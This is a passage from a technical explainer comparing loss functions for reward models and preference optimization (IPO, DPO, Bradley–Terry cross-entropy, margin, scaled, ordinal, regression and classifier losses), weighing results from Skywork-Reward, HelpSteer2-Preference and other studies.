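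Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability itself, which can't exceed 1. The loss becomes

(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where h is log(policy probability / reference probability) for the winner minus the same quantity for the loser, and τ is the weight of the drift penalty, like β in DPO. This is the squared-gap loss with k = 1/(2τ), applied to a policy instead of a separate reward model.

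With τ = 0.1, the target for h is 5. If everyone prefers A to B, the ratio of A's probability to B's at IPO's optimum is about 148 times its value under the reference model. If three in four people prefer A, the best value of h is 2.5, a factor of about 12. For DPO with β = 0.1, there is no finite optimum in the first case, and the optimal factor in the second is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so IPO sets the same target for nearly every pair, however close the two answers are. A wrong label still pushes the policy towards a lead of 5 in the wrong direction. IPO limits how far one label can move the policy, but it can't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones.

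### A test of eight losses

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report the most direct comparison of loss shapes. They trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on about 82,000 pairs with each of eight losses and measured pairwise accuracy on RewardBench. The overall score averages the benchmark's four categories, one of which is ordinary chat.

| Loss | Overall | Chat |
|---|---|---|
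| Cross-entropy on the score gap | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| The same, with the gap divided by a constant | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Focal with a different weighting | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 | 96.4 |
| Squared gap | 92.3 | 90.2 |
| Separate classification of winners and losers | 87.6 | 74.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that plain Bradley–Terry training is the best choice overall. The variant in the second row divides every gap by a constant, which changes the units of the scores and the effective learning rate but not how the best fit ranks the items. It still moved the chat score by 1.5 points, which suggests that the small differences deserve little weight. The paper gives no error bars, so the focal and hinge losses may well be just as good as cross-entropy.

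The tempered logarithm belongs to the family that Zhang and Sabuncu proposed for noisy labels, (1 − p^q)/q, with q above 1. With q in that range, badly misranked pairs affect training even less than they do under the sigmoid loss. It came within a point of cross-entropy, but the test was unlikely to reveal an advantage because the training labels were unusually consistent. Nearly three quarters of the pairs came from a collection in which another reward model had scored five answers to each prompt and labeled the highest and lowest as winner and loser. Labels from a single fixed model don't contradict each other, and the best and worst of five answers are seldom close.

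Liu and colleagues also cleaned one set of adversarial safety prompts by removing every example whose preference label disagreed with an earlier version of their reward model.

The choice of data mattered more than the choice among the seven paired losses, whose scores span 1.5 points. The same 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.1 when trained on a popular mixture of about 700,000 pairs, 5.7 points below its score with the paper's smaller selection. Removing about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with the test prompts raised the score from 93.8 to 94.3, although one would expect such overlap to have inflated the score.

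### Using degrees of preference

Annotators often record how much better the winner is, for example "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Cross-entropy ignores this information. Two simple modifications use a number s for the degree, usually 1, 2 or 3:

margin loss = −log σ(m − s)

scaled loss = −s log σ(m).

The margin loss, which Meta introduced with its language model Llama 2, requires a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. If three in four people choose A, the best gap under cross-entropy is 1.10, which is the log-odds of their choices. Under the margin loss, the best gap is 1.78 if everyone reports a preference strength of 1, and 3.70 if everyone reports 3, so the gap no longer matches the log-odds.

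The scaled loss treats a strong preference as if the pair appeared several times in the data. If everyone reports the same degree of preference, the best gap stays at 1.10, but it changes when degrees differ. Suppose two people find A slightly better and one finds B much better. Ordinary cross-entropy puts A ahead by log 2, or 0.69. The scaled loss counts two votes for A and three for B, so B leads by 0.41. This can protect a minority with more at stake, which plain comparisons can't do, but it also gives more influence to anyone who habitually clicks "much better".

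*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares the plain, margin and scaled losses on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, using 6,766 training pairs and a separately chosen learning rate for each loss. The plain and margin losses both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. Each pair had one averaged label, so the scaled loss worked mainly by giving more weight to pairs with a clear preference.

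That advantage did not carry over when the researchers trained the language model directly with DPO versions of the three losses. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, the model scored 52.8 with the plain loss, 52.6 with the margin loss and 52.9 with the scaled loss. The confidence intervals extend more than two points either way.

### A probability for every degree, including ties

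The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are arbitrary, since nobody knows whether "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces them with cut-off points learned from the data, a standard statistical method called ordinal regression. Like the Bradley–Terry model, this method assumes that a person perceives the score gap with a random logistic error. The person then reports the category that the perceived gap falls into.

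Suppose the cut-offs are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. A perceived gap above 2 counts as "much better", one between 0.5 and 2 as "slightly better", and one between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie. The probability of each answer about A is then as follows:

| True gap | Much better | Slightly better | Tie | Slightly worse | Much worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 26% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 32% | 11% | 6% | 2% |

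The ordinal loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded answer. With a single cut-off at zero, it is ordinary cross-entropy, so it extends the standard method. A tie pulls the two scores together, as the label of 0.5 did in the 2017 robot experiments, but the ordinal model also predicts how often ties occur.

Gaps can still grow without limit, because once every training pair falls in the right category, multiplying all scores and cut-offs by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss further. The paper proves this and also reports it in training, where the cut-offs kept growing until a penalty on their squares stopped them.

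They compared the ordinal loss with three simpler ways of using degrees of preference: the margin loss, the scaled loss and soft labels. Soft labels replace the label of 1 with a fixed probability for each degree, such as 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest. The comparison covered six combinations of model and dataset, using three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two datasets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3.

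| Loss | Average RewardBench accuracy over the six combinations |
|---|---|
| Ordinal, with symmetric cut-offs | 78.5% |
| Scaled | 76.8% |
| Margin | 75.4% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% |

The ordinal loss had the highest accuracy in only three of the six combinations, and the ranking is uncertain because each combination was run once. On HelpSteer2, the ordinal loss beat the scaled loss by 8.6 points with Llama but lost to it by 2.1 points with Mistral. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of the six combinations, which agrees with the result for the 70-billion-parameter model.

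Plain cross-entropy appears only in a separate comparison of the size of the models' errors. When the cross-entropy model misranked a test pair, the wrong answer led by 3.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for the ordinal model. The researchers describe this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. But score units differ between models. The penalty on the cut-offs keeps the ordinal model's scores small, while eight passes over the data let the cross-entropy model's scores grow. It would be more informative to compare each error with the same model's typical gap. The ordinal model also made 35% fewer errors, which doesn't depend on units.

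The first corrupted-label test shifted labels by one degree. Even with every label shifted, accuracy stayed between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% on the original labels. This is a mild test, because a one-degree shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

They also replaced some labels with random ones. Accuracy matched the original with 25% of the labels replaced, and the model still learned useful distinctions with 50% replaced. A random label on a seven-point scale reverses the winner only three times in seven, so replacing half of the labels reverses the winner in about 21% of all comparisons. The main results on corrupted labels cover only the ordinal loss, so they don't show whether that loss tolerates errors better than cross-entropy.

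### Fitting ratings

A developer can also ask people to rate each answer separately, then use ordinary regression to minimize the squared difference between the network's output and the rating. The scores are on the same scale as the ratings, so an answer rated 4 out of 4 should score about 4 whatever the prompt. Cross-entropy, by contrast, determines only differences between scores. The best Bradley–Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave RewardBench answers scores between −33.5 and 2.7, which mean little except when comparing answers to the same prompt. Ratings are therefore better suited to tasks such as discarding all training examples below a certain quality.

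The same annotators both rated and compared the answers in HelpSteer2, so the dataset allows an unusually direct test of ratings against comparisons. Regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for plain cross-entropy and 92.7 for the scaled loss. The researchers conclude that the type of label matters little as long as training uses all the information in it.

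The two kinds of label also complement each other. Annotators preferred one answer overall in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Training first on the ratings and then on the comparisons raised the score to 93.7 with the scaled loss and to 92.7 with plain cross-entropy.

The datasets don't match perfectly. The researchers filtered disputed and near-even pairs out of the comparisons but kept such answers in the ratings, so cross-entropy had cleaner but fewer labels.

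In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 40 smaller language models, from 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. Regression did better on 37 of them, averaging about 76% on RewardBench against 63% for cross-entropy. They suggest that regression depends less on the quality of the starting model, because the gap was smaller for some of the strongest models. They also saw more overfitting and instability with cross-entropy.

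The cross-entropy models were probably undertrained, so the 13-point difference is not decisive. They made one pass over fewer than 7,000 pairs in batches of 64, or about 106 updates. The regression models made two passes over about 20,000 rated answers, or roughly 600 updates. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 68.7 with cross-entropy in this study, while Liu and colleagues reached 92.5 with the same model and loss but a much larger dataset. The experiment shows that ratings are the safer choice for a small dataset and a short training run, but it doesn't show that cross-entropy fails in general.

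Regression also benefited from the comparisons. Each answer had five ratings, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To get a single score, Ahrabian and colleagues weighted these five attributes, choosing the weights that best predicted people's choices on held-out pairs.

These weights may matter a great deal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also trained Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B on the HelpSteer2 ratings, but their paper, *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, describes averaging the ratings rather than tuning weights for these models. Their models scored 55.8 and 66.0, compared with 64.6 and 77.6 for those of Ahrabian and colleagues. Weighting verbosity and correctness equally is an obvious handicap, though other details of training also differed.

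The paper mainly aims to combine the two methods. One network produces a representation of the answer, which two small output layers take as input. The training loss is the sum of the cross-entropy loss on one layer and the squared error on the ratings for the other. The table shows RewardBench scores for Gemma 2B when the first layer is trained on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons.

| Training | 40,000 comparisons | 400,000 comparisons |
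|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 64.2 | 68.2 |
| Margin loss | 66.1 | 70.2 |
| Label smoothing | 61.1 | 70.6 |
| Cross-entropy, trained jointly with ratings | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The joint model used extra data, HelpSteer2 in the first column and 240,000 answers with ratings from GPT models in the second, so its results show that ratings add useful information, but not that joint training is better for a given amount of data. When Zhang and colleagues selected the best of up to 405 answers with the plain Gemma reward model, the gold score fell as the number of answers grew, but with the joint model it kept rising, even when they used only the cross-entropy output. They suggest that a representation is harder for a policy to exploit when it is also trained to track correctness, coherence and verbosity.

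### Classifying winners and losers separately

Sun, Shen and Ton removed the pairing from the loss in their 2024 study. Their classifier sees one answer at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison:

loss = −log σ(winner's score) − log(1 − σ(loser's score)).

Another way to fit a reward is to train a classifier to predict whether an answer is a winner, then use its log-odds as the reward. One argument for this is that selecting answers requires only ranking them correctly, so a reward model doesn't need to predict the probability of each choice. Any ordinary classifier will work, including decision trees, which are awkward to train on the difference between two answers' scores.

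With unlimited labels, and if each answer's score can be set independently, the classifier's score for an answer is the log-odds of its average chance of winning. In the earlier example of three stories, B wins 72.5% of its comparisons, A 55% and C 22.5%. Their scores are therefore 0.97, 0.20 and −1.24, which put the stories in the same order as the cross-entropy fit and the Borda count.

However, the classifier ignores how good the opposing story is. Suppose story A is compared only with masterpieces and wins 30% of the time, while story B is compared only with rough drafts and wins 70%. The classifier scores B 1.7 points higher, even if A is much better. Cross-entropy takes the opposing stories' scores into account, provided other comparisons or shared features connect the stories.

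Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The reward models were small networks or decision trees that took each answer's representation as input, and gold reward models supplied the labels. Sun and colleagues measured how much the gold score improved when each trained reward model picked the best of 500 answers, with five random seeds per setting.

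The simulated annotator chose the better answer with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap in gold score and β controls the quality of the labels. Six values of β, from 0.5 to 10, gave error rates from 38% down to 5%, with 40,000 labels each time. Cross-entropy did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As the error rate rose, the classifiers' performance declined less and overtook that of cross-entropy. In a separate test at β = 1 with 5,000 to 40,000 labels, the classifiers did better at every size.

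The annotator in this experiment follows the Bradley–Terry model at every error rate, because changing β only rescales the scores. A failure of the Bradley–Terry assumption therefore can't explain the classifier's advantage. With enough data and a well-trained network, maximum likelihood under the correct model should be hard to beat. More likely, cross-entropy on score gaps overfits more when a small network has limited, noisy data. The annotator makes most errors on close pairs and never flips labels at a constant rate, so the results provide little evidence about careless clicking, which also affects easy pairs.

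In Liu and colleagues' test, the same classifier loss came last by almost five points. Their labels were cleaner, which should favor cross-entropy according to Sun and colleagues' results. The quality of the answers each answer was compared against also varied more. Sun and colleagues drew both answers in a pair at random from one language model, so winning and losing answers were compared against answers of roughly equal quality. Liu and colleagues' Skywork data combine several sources, and in one of them the losing answers come from strong models and look good apart from a deliberate error. These losing answers may be better than many winning answers from the other sources, but a classifier still has to learn that they are bad.

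Sun and colleagues also tried pairing answers to different prompts, which both losses allow. This improved the reward models, especially when the two answers to a prompt were usually similar in quality. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the annotator's judgments more reliable. Comparing across prompts would also settle whether a good bear story should score higher than a good recipe. A gold reward model can score any two answers on one scale, but a person may find such a comparison meaningless.

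### Which comparisons are fair

Tests on consistent labels favor plain cross-entropy, or at least show no reason to replace it. This is expected, since the alternatives mostly protect against contradictory or wrong labels. In 2026, the mixture correction beat cross-entropy in the main reward-model tests, which included added label flips, and Soft-TAC beat it in a racing game where a simple reward could not fit all the labels. Neither result contradicts the 2024 Skywork table, which contains no test with deliberately wrong labels and so supports a narrower conclusion than its wide citation might suggest.

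Richer labels and a better loss are separate advantages. An ordinal model trained on seven categories has more information than a model trained on two, though both minimize the negative log probability of the recorded label. The ordinal loss can be compared fairly with the scaled and margin losses, because all of them use the degree of preference. Its lead over plain cross-entropy mainly shows that degrees of preference are worth collecting. Recording them takes little extra work if the annotator is already looking at both answers, whereas rating every answer takes more.

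The comparison also depends on the measure of success. RewardBench checks only which answer scores higher, so its scores don't reflect whether a loss matches how often people choose each answer, as cross-entropy does, or discards that frequency, as the hinge loss does. The difference matters when a developer weighs the reward against a drift penalty. RewardBench's labels seem sound. In a sample of 50 pairs that the best models in Ahrabian and colleagues' study often got wrong, the majority verdict of three annotators agreed with the labels 98% of the time. But Liu and colleagues, who raised their score to 96.8 with further data selection, said they could not tell whether the gain reflected a better reward or overfitting to the benchmark.

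Liu and colleagues provide the fairest test of the loss's shape because they changed only the loss, but they report just one result per loss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* provides the fairest test of ratings against comparisons, because both used the same answers and annotators, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. Sun and colleagues have the best-controlled noise and the most repetitions, but their labels are simulated and their networks are small. None of the three combines human labels, a known error rate and repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two between these losses are too small to guide a choice.
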